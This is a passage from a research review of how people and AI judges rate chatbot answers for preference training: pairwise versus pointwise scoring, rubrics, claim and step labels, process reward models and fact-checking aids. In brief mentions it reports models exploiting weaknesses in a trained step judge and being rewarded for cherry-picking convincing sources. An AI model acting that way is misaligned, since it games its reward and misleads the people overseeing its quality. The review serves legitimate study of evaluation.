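A rater needs the same facts to judge which of two answers is more accurate as to judge which is better overall. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that someone who judges code without understanding its syntax may fall back on features such as style. Asking that person which program is "more correct" doesn't give them the knowledge they lack. In Xing's model, the effort of acquiring information stays the same, so there is no reason to expect β to rise unless the question leads raters to make that effort.

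A separate question about accuracy can record errors that raters notice but overlook when making an overall choice. Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a polished wrong one. Three-quarters of the raters who miss the error choose the polished answer, whichever question they are asked. Among those who notice it, half still choose the polished answer overall, but none choose it as the more accurate one.

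| Raters who find the error | Correct answer's share, overall choice | Correct answer's share, accuracy question |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.5% | 47.5% |
| 60% | 40% | 70% |

If 30% of labelers find the error, the correct answer loses whether they are asked for an overall choice or about accuracy. If 60% find it, the correct answer wins only on the accuracy question. These figures are invented, but they suggest why separate ratings could help GPT-4, which sometimes detected an error but still chose the wrong answer, and could do little for crowdworkers who hadn't checked for errors.

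### Comparing two answers or scoring one at a time

An organizer must also decide whether raters see two answers together (pairwise judgment) or score each one alone (pointwise judgment). Most evidence on how this choice affects bias toward surface cues comes from language models acting as judges.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested five models on 319 pairs in which one answer looked good but failed to follow the instruction. All five did better when they scored each answer alone than when they compared the two. GPT-4o-mini was right on 78% of pairs when scoring and 68% when comparing. On ordinary chatbot answers, four of the five models agreed with people's choices more often when comparing. GPT-4o matched them 69% of the time when comparing and 52% when scoring.

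The researchers also read the explanations for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the model had correctly described the weaknesses of the worse answer before choosing it. The researchers had models comment on each answer separately before comparing the two. This raised a small Llama model's accuracy on the misleading pairs from 49% to 71%, while GPT-4o, already at 86%, barely improved. Human raters could follow the same procedure, but the researchers tested it only on models.

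In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues had four models judge pairs of answers, either by choosing between them or by scoring each separately. They then rewrote the losing answer in a more confident, wordier or more flattering style. The rewrite reversed about 35% of the pairwise choices but only 9% of the verdicts based on separate scores.

Separate scores are harder to reverse partly because they are less sensitive to differences of any kind. This helps when two answers are equally good. In another of Tripathi and colleagues' tests, both answers followed every instruction, and separate scores correctly tied in 85% to 93% of cases, compared with 2% to 7% for pairwise judgments. But ties are a problem when one answer is better. *PersEvalBench* (2026) had five AI judges assess 403 pairs in which one answer made better use of what the chatbot knew about the user.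 Pairwise comparison identified the better answer 89.0% of the time, while separate scores identified it 63.0% of the time and tied on another 35.9%.

Separate scores favored the worse answer in only about 1% of pairs, compared with 11% for comparisons. An organizer who can send ties to an expert might therefore prefer separate scores, while one who needs a label for every pair would probably do better with comparisons.

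### Whether people behave the same way

The closest study with human labelers is *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), which used 500 pairs of answers. Thirteen Mechanical Turk workers scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared them in pairs. The two methods gave different results for 59% of the pairs, mostly because one method produced a tie. The winner was reversed in only 14% of all pairs, and some of those reversals must come from using different people for each method.

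Neither method favored longer answers. In the comparisons, preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. But the researchers had capped the answers' length, so a bias toward long answers had little room to appear. They also asked some raters for reasons, but their reasons don't show which method draws more attention to accuracy. According to the paper's abstract, people scoring single answers favored dense ones, but in one of the paper's examples, the people making comparisons favored them.

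The choice of method affected the result of one evaluation. Bansal and colleagues used a reward model trained on an AI judge's comparisons to select a language model's best answers. This selection raised the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points when people compared the two models' answers directly, and by 4.3 points when they scored each answer individually.

Older research on consumer choices suggests that comparison can *reduce* reliance on surface features. Hsee (1996) asked people to value two secondhand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Among people who saw only one dictionary, offers were higher for the one that looked new ($24 versus $20). People who saw both offered more for the one with more entries ($27 versus $19).

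A torn cover on a music dictionary is easy to notice, even for the many people who don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. Hsee (1998) found the same pattern with dinnerware. People judging one set at a time valued 24 intact pieces more than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones, but people who saw both sets preferred the larger one. He concluded that separate evaluations often depend on what is easy to evaluate rather than on what matters.

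This principle gives mixed predictions for AI answers. A rater who sees 70 °C and 85 °C side by side can tell that at least one of them is wrong, but someone scoring the 85 °C answer alone doesn't have that clue. However, the comparison doesn't show which number is right, and it makes a difference in length more obvious. Comparison may therefore help raters who go on to look up the answer and mislead those who don't. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, notes that the experiments don't settle whether either way of evaluating is reliable.

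Separate scores also require everyone to use the scale the same way. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), raters' average scores for aesthetics ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One rater gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. Raters agreed more when they compared pairs, although a shared bias could have caused that agreement.

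A compromise is to show two answers together but collect a score for each, as Hosking and colleagues did. They relied on an earlier study in which a similar format gave the best agreement among raters. None of these studies planted factual errors and measured whether polish misled raters more when they compared answers than when they scored each one separately. The two-by-two test could do this by having some raters compare the answers and others score them individually.

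### Turning separate ratings into one reward

A project that collects separate ratings still has to combine them into one number for training. The usual method is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × clarity + w₃ × detail + w₄ × tone,

where the weights add up to 1. Suppose raters score the two Everest answers from 1 to 5 and everyone finds the error.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Detail | Tone |
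|---|---|---|---|---|
| "About 70 °C" | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Long explanation, 85 °C | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

With equal weights, the short, correct answer scores 3.25 and the long, wrong one scores 3.75. The wrong answer wins even though every rater gave it the lowest possible score for accuracy, because the other three scales concern presentation. If accuracy has half the weight and the other scales share the rest equally, the correct answer wins by 3.83 to 2.83. The two answers tie when accuracy has one third of the weight.

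A larger weight on accuracy can't make up for errors that raters miss. If raters who miss an error in the long answer give it 5 for accuracy, the weight that accuracy needs depends on how many raters find the error.

| Raters who find the error | Long answer's average accuracy score | Break-even weight on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 33% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 50% |
| 25% | 4.0 | 67% |
| 10% | 4.6 | 83% |
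| 0% | 5.0 | None below 100% |

An organizer could avoid weights by choosing the answer with the higher accuracy score and using the other scores only to break ties. But with a few raters per answer, an accuracy lead of 0.4 could easily be due to chance, so this rule needs a minimum margin, below which the answers count as tied.

Nvidia's *HelpSteer* and *HelpSteer2* have separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For *HelpSteer2*, Nvidia combined the scores using fixed weights, with a negative weight for verbosity. A designer can't make that adjustment directly when the data contain only overall choices. In 2025, however, Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* returned to overall preferences.

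Another option is to estimate the weights from people's overall choices. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) did this in *LFQA-HP-1M* for nine qualities of long answers, which they scored using software and language models. Coherence and completeness predicted people's choices best, and factuality had only a moderate weight. The resulting formula predicted choices about as well as leading AI judges did.

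Weights learned this way describe what people chose, which may not be what a designer wants to reward. About 70% of the 5,074 comparisons in the sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the preferred answer was the one with the higher vote score and nobody had told voters to check facts. If voters overlook errors, the formula will give factuality little weight, which reintroduces the bias that separate ratings were supposed to remove. The factuality scores were also imperfect, which tends to lower their estimated weight.

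### Judging one rule at a time

Some projects ask raters about specific rules instead of broad qualities. DeepMind's Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, had 23 rules, including one against pretending to have a human identity. Raters judged whether a conversation broke a particular rule. DeepMind trained a model on those judgments and used it alongside an ordinary preference model.

A narrow rule leaves less room for interpretation than "Which answer is better?" and shows what went wrong when an answer fails. Raters can apply some rules from the text alone, such as one against a chatbot claiming to be human, but a general rule against false statements takes as much checking as a question about accuracy.

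A rule written for a single prompt can make answers easier to check. If the rule is "States that water boils at about 70 °C", its author has already looked up the fact, and each rater only has to read the answer. A list of such rules is called a rubric. Writing a rubric for every prompt takes expert time, and a rater who follows it closely may ignore a mistake that its author didn't anticipate.

Rubrics have also become a common source of rewards for training. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models trained on checklists followed instructions better than models trained with preference-based reward models. They also cite a 2026 study in which rubric rewards worked better than direct overall scores in medicine and science. They caution that much of this work derives rubrics from reference answers, an approach that may work less well where experts dispute the right answer. These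 results are about rubrics as a training signal, so they don't show that human raters check more carefully when they use one.

### The case for overall choices

In Yang and colleagues' own experiment, overall choices worked better than rubric scores. The lawyers chose between two documents on some tasks, and on others scored one document at a time against a rubric written by legal experts. Their choices favored the document written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time, while their rubric scores favored it only 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. Choosing between two documents took a median of 1.9 minutes, while scoring one took 4.7 minutes.

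The advantage was larger after pooling the lawyers' judgments for each task. The rankings from overall choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for those from rubric scores. In about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual rubric criteria, the better and worse documents got the same number of points. The rubrics apparently missed much of what distinguished the documents, such as depth of analysis and handling of ambiguity. Experienced lawyers may recognize these qualities without being able to list them in advance.

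But the length-reversal test suggested that about two-thirds of the lead in overall choices came from length. Without that part, the better document would win about 57% of the time, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. The 57% comes from a smaller set of comparisons, and length may have influenced the rubric scores too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that overall choices may have been faster partly because lawyers used shortcuts such as favoring the longer document.

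Lawyers made overall judgments while comparing documents and rubric judgments while scoring them individually, so the experiment can't show whether comparison or the overall question helped. The documents also had no planted legal errors, so the result doesn't establish that an overall choice is better at catching false statements.

Overall choices make most sense when quality is hard to define and the answers contain few claims to check. When an answer contains a checkable claim, an organizer could have someone with the time and knowledge to check it judge accuracy separately, and let other raters choose between the answers that pass. Yang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, a different combination in which raters consult a rubric while comparing two answers, without adding up points.

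## Marking errors in sentences, claims and steps

A separate accuracy score still covers the whole answer, so a rater can give one without checking any particular statement. Some projects instead have raters judge an answer in pieces. Suppose a chatbot works out the boiling point on Everest like this:

"The summit of Mount Everest is 8,849 metres above sea level. The boiling point of water falls by about 1 °C for every 600 metres of altitude. Dividing 8,849 by 600 gives about 15, so water boils at about 85 °C on the summit. This is why food takes longer to cook there."

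The second sentence is wrong because the boiling point falls by 1 °C about every 300 metres. The division is correct, but it uses the wrong figure, so the resulting temperature is wrong.

A rater who highlights spans of text marks "600 metres" and "85 °C" and gives a reason for each. A rater who judges claims decides separately whether the height, the rate, the division, the temperature and the cooking time are correct. A rater who grades steps accepts the first sentence, rejects the second, and can stop there because the solution already contains an error.

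| Method | What the rater records | Possible training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Overall choice | This answer wins or loses against another | One preference pair |
| Spans | Two marked phrases, with reasons | A penalty at each phrase, or a corrected version preferred to the original |
| Claims | True, false, true, false, true | A score of 60%, or a label for each claim |
| Steps | Correct, then incorrect | A label for each step up to the first mistake |

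A rater who judges a response piece by piece has to give a verdict on the 600-metre figure, which is easy to overlook when making an overall choice. Like a separate question about accuracy, this method helps only if the rater looks the figure up.

### Clause-by-clause scores

Krishna and colleagues found that their freelancers were much better than crowdworkers at spotting altered clauses. They also compared two ways of scoring 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. In one, three raters each scored the whole summary for faithfulness to the source. In the other, three raters judged whether the source supported each clause, and the summary's score was the percentage of supported clauses.

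The table shows the standard deviation of different raters' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale. Lower numbers mean closer agreement.

| Summaries | Whole-summary scores | Clause-by-clause scores |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Both methods ranked the summarization systems in the same order, but the clause scores gave more precise estimates.

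Part of this improvement is automatic, because an average of many judgments varies less than a single one. If raters flipped a coin for each clause of a 25-clause summary, their scores would have a standard deviation of 10 points, still below the 14.0 for whole-summary scores. But the three actual raters all gave the same verdict on 82% of the clauses from story summaries and 74% of those from biomedical ones, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips.

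Different people did the two kinds of scoring, and the clause raters also saw suggested passages from the source, so the size of the pieces may not explain the whole difference. The comparison measured agreement rather than accuracy, so a mistake that all the raters shared would not have lowered agreement.

Judging every clause of a long summary is slow, so Krishna and colleagues used the completed judgments to estimate the scores if each rater had judged only a random half of the clauses. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores, and the standard deviation between raters rose by 30% to 40%.

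Judging only half the clauses would probably save less than half the time. In a related test, raters took a median of 116 seconds for each of the first five clauses in a summary but 41 seconds per clause overall, because they first had to become familiar with the source. Sampling can also miss a rare but serious error, such as one wrong dose. If three raters each judge their own random half, the chance that at least one sees a given clause is 87.5%, compared with 50% if they all judge the same half.

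### Rewards for each sentence

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used marked errors to train a model. They selected 15 crowdworkers from about 70 applicants and gave them answers to factual questions and Wikipedia passages to check the answers against. The workers marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, sentences with wrong or unverifiable facts, and passage sentences with information the answer had left out. The workers also compared four answers to each question in pairs. Each task took about six minutes per question.

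Two workers judging the same answer agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence had a factual error and 83% of the time on whether a phrase was irrelevant. Wu and colleagues say agreement was lower for the pairwise comparisons.

Workers weren't supposed to mark a factual error in text they had already marked as irrelevant, so a false statement that was also off topic was recorded only as irrelevant. An organizer who wants to count false statements should let raters mark both problems.

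The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error and combined the three with fixed weights. If the factuality model scored every sentence of the Everest answer correctly, the four sentences would earn +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Each additional true sentence earns another 0.5, which encourages longer answers. The relevance reward counters this by penalizing padding. When Wu and colleagues removed it, answers became 76% longer, and the model copied large amounts of text from the passages.

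People then compared this system's answers with those of a model trained on the overall choices. They found fewer factual errors in the new system's answers, and judged them more complete on 19.5% of questions and less complete on 9.5%. Their overall preferences were closer, with 30.5% for the new system's answer, 24.5% for the other model's, and ties on the rest. With 200 questions, that difference could easily be due to chance.

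### Grading the steps of a solution

In the same year, OpenAI applied a similar idea to mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label was for ambiguous cases, such as a step that was technically valid but subtly misleading. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels covering 75,000 solutions.

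The researchers used the labels only up to the first incorrect step. A labeler who checks whether a solution is correct without relying on its final answer has to look for the first mistake anyway, so recording its location should add little work.

They then trained a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct, and scored each solution by multiplying these probabilities. If the model gave the four Everest sentences 0.95, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.95, the answer would score about 0.08, whereas averaging its five claims gives 60%. Multiplication prevents correct steps from making up for a wrong one, but it also penalizes longer solutions. If each step has a 98% chance of being correct, a solution with five steps scores 0.90 and one with 20 steps scores 0.67.

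When this reward model picked the best of many attempted solutions, it chose a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on whether the final answers were right. The two models had different training data, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment that compared both kinds of labels on identical solutions. The model trained on step labels did better again, but those labels came from a large reward model instead of people. These results show that step labels can train a better reward model, but not whether a confident explanation misleads people less when they grade it step by step.

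Lightman and colleagues also avoided wasting labelers' time on obvious mistakes by selecting solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model. In the smaller experiment, a similar selection method made each label about 2.6 times as useful. A preference project with an answer key could choose pairs in which the wrong answer looks convincing.

Since then, developers have automated much of this labeling. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the common method, Monte Carlo estimation. A model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the known final answer. Most completions from "every 600 metres" would end at the wrong answer, 85 °C, so that step would score low.

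*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that such scores are noisy and depend heavily on which model writes the continuations. If the model corrects the mistake as it continues, the bad step still gets a good score. *SCAN* (2025) describes a way to reduce this noise. Models trained on its small, automatically labeled dataset outperformed ones trained on the human labels in PRM800K.

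*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes other methods, which either use formal proof tools to label steps or ask people only about steps where the automatic signal is uncertain. It also covers work on reducing length bias in process reward models, so automation hasn't eliminated that problem. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that a model can still learn to exploit weaknesses in a trained step judge, and replaces the judge with programmed checks where possible.

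Many of these methods need a known final answer or a formal way to check each step, so they are little help with summaries or tax advice.

### Highlighting what raters like and dislike

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, combined span marking with an ordinary comparison. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote two answers to each of a set of deliberately difficult questions. Each question came with a restaurant review, news article, Wikipedia page or AI research paper as its source document.

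Four annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in both answers and ticked reasons from a list. They then chose the better answer and explained the choice. On average, they marked 0.5 liked spans and 4.7 disliked spans per answer.

The Llama model then fixed the disliked spans in the answer one at a time, from left to right. Each new version became the preferred answer in a pair with the version before it. For the Everest answer, the model would first correct the 600 metres and then the 85 °C, so the version in between would have the right rate but the wrong temperature. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such inconsistencies may make some intermediate versions worse, although training treats every version as an improvement. The model could also replace one wrong figure with another, because it writes the corrections itself.

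The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of answers, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a simple choice. But it produced an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one, because each disliked span in the two answers added a pair to the original comparison.

The researchers trained the same Llama model on different kinds of pairs, then had four people compare the resulting models' answers to 40 new questions. The table shows each model's Elo rating.

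| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Chosen answer over rejected answer | 277 | 1465 |
| First edit over original | 277 | 1525 |
| Final rewrite over original | 277 | 1612 |
| Each edit over the previous version, random sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Each edit over the previous version, all pairs | 1,303 | 1634 |

A 169-point lead over the model trained on simple choices means an expected win rate of 73%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 81%.

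Using nearly five times as many pairs raised the rating by only 14 points, which could easily be chance, so the advantage seems to come from the kind of pair rather than the number. The study had no model trained on rewrites made without human marks, so some of the gain might have come simply from asking Llama to revise its work.

Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47) but hardly at all on which spans to mark or why. CH-Wang and colleagues note that annotators didn't have to mark every good or bad feature, so two people could mark different things without disagreeing. This is reasonable for collecting opinions, but it means an organizer can't assume that an annotator checked an unmarked sentence and found it correct.

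The instructions also told annotators to skim the source document. Only three of the 19 listed reasons for disliking a span concerned accuracy, while others included wordiness, repetition and unsuitable tone. The marks therefore recorded taste as well as errors. The study didn't test whether marking made annotators rely less on the text's length or confidence.

### Why the extra cost may be higher elsewhere

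The extra 36 seconds covered about ten marks, or 3.5 seconds each, and annotators ticked nearly four reasons per mark. They could not have done all of this in the extra time alone, so the marking probably replaced some of the thinking that a simple choice already required. CH-Wang and colleagues give much the same explanation. Their annotators had to read a hard question and two long answers carefully with either method.

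On an easier task, marking errors has less thinking to replace. The professional annotators in the *PERSONAJUDGE* study took a median of 47 seconds to compare two chatbot replies for helpfulness. Adding 36 seconds would make each comparison 77% longer, and four marks at 15 seconds each would more than double the time. The extra time might be worth paying for, since raters are most likely to have skipped the checking when they chose quickly, but budgeting for a 9% increase would be too little.

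### Checklists written in advance

A rubric splits the judgment into separate criteria before the rater sees the answer. For *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote a list of two to ten yes-or-no questions for each of 1,147 prompts. They worked from the prompt alone, so an attractive answer couldn't influence the criteria. If the prompt requests a walking tour for elderly people, one question might be whether the route includes rest breaks.

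The researchers chose difficult pairs of answers. In many of them, the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident. Seven AI judges picked the better answer 39% to 57% of the time without a rubric and 73% to 85% of the time with the experts' rubrics.

Two people also judged 100 of the pairs. They were right 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Google's Gemini. This suggests that people using a poor rubric can do little better than guessing. It doesn't show that rubrics help human raters, because nobody measured how well people did without one.

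One prompt was a question about the savings on "120000 for 30 year" that gave no interest rate. The experts' rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate. The AI-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so a rater who followed it would favor an answer that had simply assumed a rate of 3%.

Raters can also misuse a good rubric by just counting the items each answer meets. In one case, both answers failed an essential requirement, and an AI judge chose the one that met four of the five items. People could make the same mistake, so the organizer should say which items an answer must meet.

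People can still answer inconsistently when a judgment is split into small questions. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters used a rubric to grade students' work on an economics task. Their agreement on the total score was 0.65 (Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as Fleiss' kappa), but it was only 0.30 for coherence and 0.17 for a yes-or-no question about argumentation. An organizer who checks agreement only on the total could miss the lower agreement on individual questions.

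None of these studies measured whether judging an answer in pieces makes people rely less on length or tone. Krishna and colleagues measured agreement between raters, and Lightman and colleagues measured the quality of trained models. Wu and colleagues measured both, as did CH-Wang and colleagues. *RubricBench* comes closest because it includes misleading pairs, but to measure this effect it would have needed a comparison group of people who judged without rubrics.

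Hosking and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. Their crowdworkers checked for specific kinds of error, though in whole answers rather than smaller pieces, and still marked fewer factual errors in assertive answers, even though those answers contained more. An organizer could use the two-by-two test to find out whether smaller pieces help, by having some raters simply make an overall choice and others mark every claim before choosing.

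### What the pieces can miss

Raters can't highlight information that an answer leaves out. If an answer about a blood pressure drug never mentions kidney disease, every sentence in it may still be correct, which leaves raters no error to mark. Wu and colleagues had workers mark the missing information in the source passages instead, and the workers found that 75% of answers were incomplete. This method only works if the source contains whatever the answer should have said.

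Without a rule for omissions, raters may record them inconsistently. In *Autorubric* (2026), a second set of labels for factual accuracy agreed only moderately with the first (0.62). The disagreements typically arose because an omission was labeled a factual problem in one set but not in the other. A checklist item such as "Warns people with kidney disease" avoids this confusion if the checklist's author thinks to include it.

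Scoring an answer by its percentage of true claims also rewards padding, even if no rater prefers long answers. The Everest answer has three true claims out of five, for a score of 60%. Adding five true facts about the mountain raises the score to 80%, although the temperature is still wrong. Counting errors instead tends to penalize long answers, because they give raters more to find fault with. If every disliked span becomes a training pair, answers with many marks have more influence on the model.

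A separate pass-or-fail label for the claim that answers the question would stop padding from hiding a wrong answer. Krishna and colleagues weighted all clauses equally but acknowledged that some matter more, especially in medical summaries.

True statements can also add up to a misleading answer. Suppose a summary reads, "The company hired a new chief executive in March. Its profits doubled in the first half of the year." Both sentences may be true, but together they suggest that the new chief executive raised profits. If the increase came from selling a building in January, a rater who checks one sentence at a time will find nothing wrong. Raters could catch the problem if they were also asked a final question about the whole answer, such as "Would this give the reader a false impression?"

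Judging every piece also requires many more decisions. At 41 seconds per clause, a 25-clause summary takes about 17 minutes. Krishna and colleagues found that raters became much faster after the first fifth of a summary, and attributed this to the raters' growing familiarity with the source. Fatigue could also make raters faster. An organizer could tell the two apart by planting errors near the beginning and end of the same summaries and comparing how many the raters catch in each place.

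## Giving raters evidence, tests and critiques

Raters who mark every claim in an answer still have to look each one up. Some projects do part of that work by supplying a passage from a source, the result of a test, a written critique or an AI system's verdict. In the Everest example, a rater might see part of a table of boiling points by altitude beside the two answers. The rater could then check the number in a few seconds instead of a minute.

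In Xing's model, β should rise when information takes less effort to get, so raters should rely less on length and tone when most of the checking is already done.

### What would show that an aid reduces surface bias

An aid can make raters more accurate without making them any less dependent on polish. The table shows invented results from the two-by-two test.

| Help supplied (invented data) | Accuracy, correct answer polished | Accuracy, wrong answer polished | Average | Cue effect |
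|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 65% | 30 points |
| Aid A | 90% | 60% | 75% | 30 points |
| Aid B | 82% | 68% | 75% | 14 points |

Both aids raise average accuracy by 10 points, but only aid B reduces the effect of polish. Aid A could be the verdict of an AI checker that is also biased toward polish. Suppose the checker is always right when the correct answer is the more polished one, but right only 70% of the time when the wrong answer is more polished. If half the raters copy its verdict and the rest judge as before, the results match the second row exactly.

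Raters who copy an unbiased aid would show a smaller cue effect without having checked anything themselves. A test of the aid should therefore include comparisons that the aid gets wrong. If raters who see the aid do worse on those comparisons than raters who never saw it, they are relying on it too much.

No published study of these aids appears to have measured whether they reduce the effect of length or tone. Most measured accuracy or agreement, which is weaker evidence, and some also measured over-reliance.

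### Answers with quoted sources

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI required the model to support its answers with passages quoted from web pages. They wanted labelers to judge accuracy without doing their own research, which they considered difficult and subjective. Labelers judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim.

In the full procedure, a labeler read an answer with its references, rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well they supported each claim, and then did the same for the second answer before choosing between the two. The instructions put unsupported information first among the reasons to mark an answer down. But for most of the project, labelers could skip every step except the final choice on 90% of tasks. A comparison took about 10 minutes on average. Two labelers agreed 73% of the time, counting it as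 half an agreement when only one of them chose a tie.

Nakano and colleagues argue that references make labels more accurate and less noisy. They had no labelers judge the same answers without references, so the study can't show how much the references helped. They also warn that the method rewards a model for cherry-picking sources that labelers will find convincing, and that citations make its answers look more authoritative.

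DeepMind's GopherCite made checking even easier by attaching a word-for-word quotation to each answer. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The best versions of the system passed both tests on 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that required an explanation.

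A second evaluation used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. When raters instead saw the answers without quotations and compared them with lists of correct and incorrect answers, they judged only 22.2% both truthful and informative. GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted the company's slogan. Raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers weren't literally true. The quotation made it easy to check whether the answer was supported, but not whether it was true.

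Menick and colleagues also had raters compare GopherCite's answers with popular Reddit answers, all with sources. They report that preferences often depended on an answer's structure rather than its content. One rater found it hard to choose when both answers gave much the same information in different words, and structure is a reasonable tiebreaker there. Still, raters responded to presentation even when they had sources.

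### Source passages or an AI explanation

An AI system can also read the sources and explain what they show. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared giving people these explanations with giving them the sources. Eighty crowdworkers, 16 in each of five groups, judged the truth of claims that others had written to be hard to verify.

People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. Ten Wikipedia passages raised that to 73%, and a short ChatGPT explanation based on the same passages raised it to 74%. The explanation was much quicker, at 1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5. (Even the people with passages must have skimmed, since ten passages averaging 188 words would take over seven minutes to read at 250 words a minute.)

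ChatGPT's explanations reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table separates those claims from the rest.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| One explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |

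The passages and the explanations led to nearly the same overall accuracy but different mistakes. People who read a wrong explanation mostly believed it, so they tended to make the same mistake. If five people each have an independent 35% chance of being right, their majority is right only 24% of the time. At 54%, the figure for passages, it is right 57% of the time. An organizer who collects several labels per item should therefore prefer the passages.

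People often said they accepted an explanation because it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or reasoning was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. Such contradictions may be getting rarer, since Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent.

### An AI fact-checker for Gemini's answers

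Jain and colleagues tested more forms of help on a realistic task. They took 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters labeled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority vote served as the answer key.

The researchers then trained an AI fact-checker to work in five steps. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, explained what they implied about each claim, and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results, and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of remaining runs that agreed with the majority. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 30 of 40 usable runs, the confidence was 75%.

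The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Raters from Prolific, working without its help, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote.)

But people did better where the fact-checker was unsure. On the 280 sentences for which its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore sent those sentences to people and kept the AI's verdicts on the other 1,638, about 92% of which were right. The combined accuracy was

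(1,638 × 92.4% + 280 × 71.3%) / 1,918 = 89.3%.

This small gain over the AI alone was statistically significant. It depended on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, which isn't true of every AI system. The researchers also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they tested it on, so it may work slightly less well on new ones.

### Nine forms of help

Next, Jain and colleagues tested whether the fact-checker could help people with the sentences that were difficult for it. They ran ten experiments, each with a different group of raters, averaging about 72 people. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and one saw two complete fact-checks that argued for opposite verdicts. The table gives results for five of the groups on the 280 sentences.

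| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing fact-checks | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

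(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy.)

Quotations without a verdict were the only aid that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but caused strong over-reliance when it was wrong, whether or not raters also saw a confidence score. A verdict with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance. With a verdict alone, the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant. Raters over-relied on the AI even though the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong.

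The advantage of quotations is less certain than it looks in the table. Its p-value was 0.023, and with nine forms of help tested, one such result could occur by chance. But chance is a less likely explanation because Si and colleagues had found the same pattern, with source material misleading people less than an AI's conclusions did.

These figures also give a rough idea of when to show a verdict. If a is the share of verdicts that are right, raters who see the verdict and reasoning do better than raters who see only quotations when

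86a + 45(1 − a) > 79.3a + 64(1 − a),

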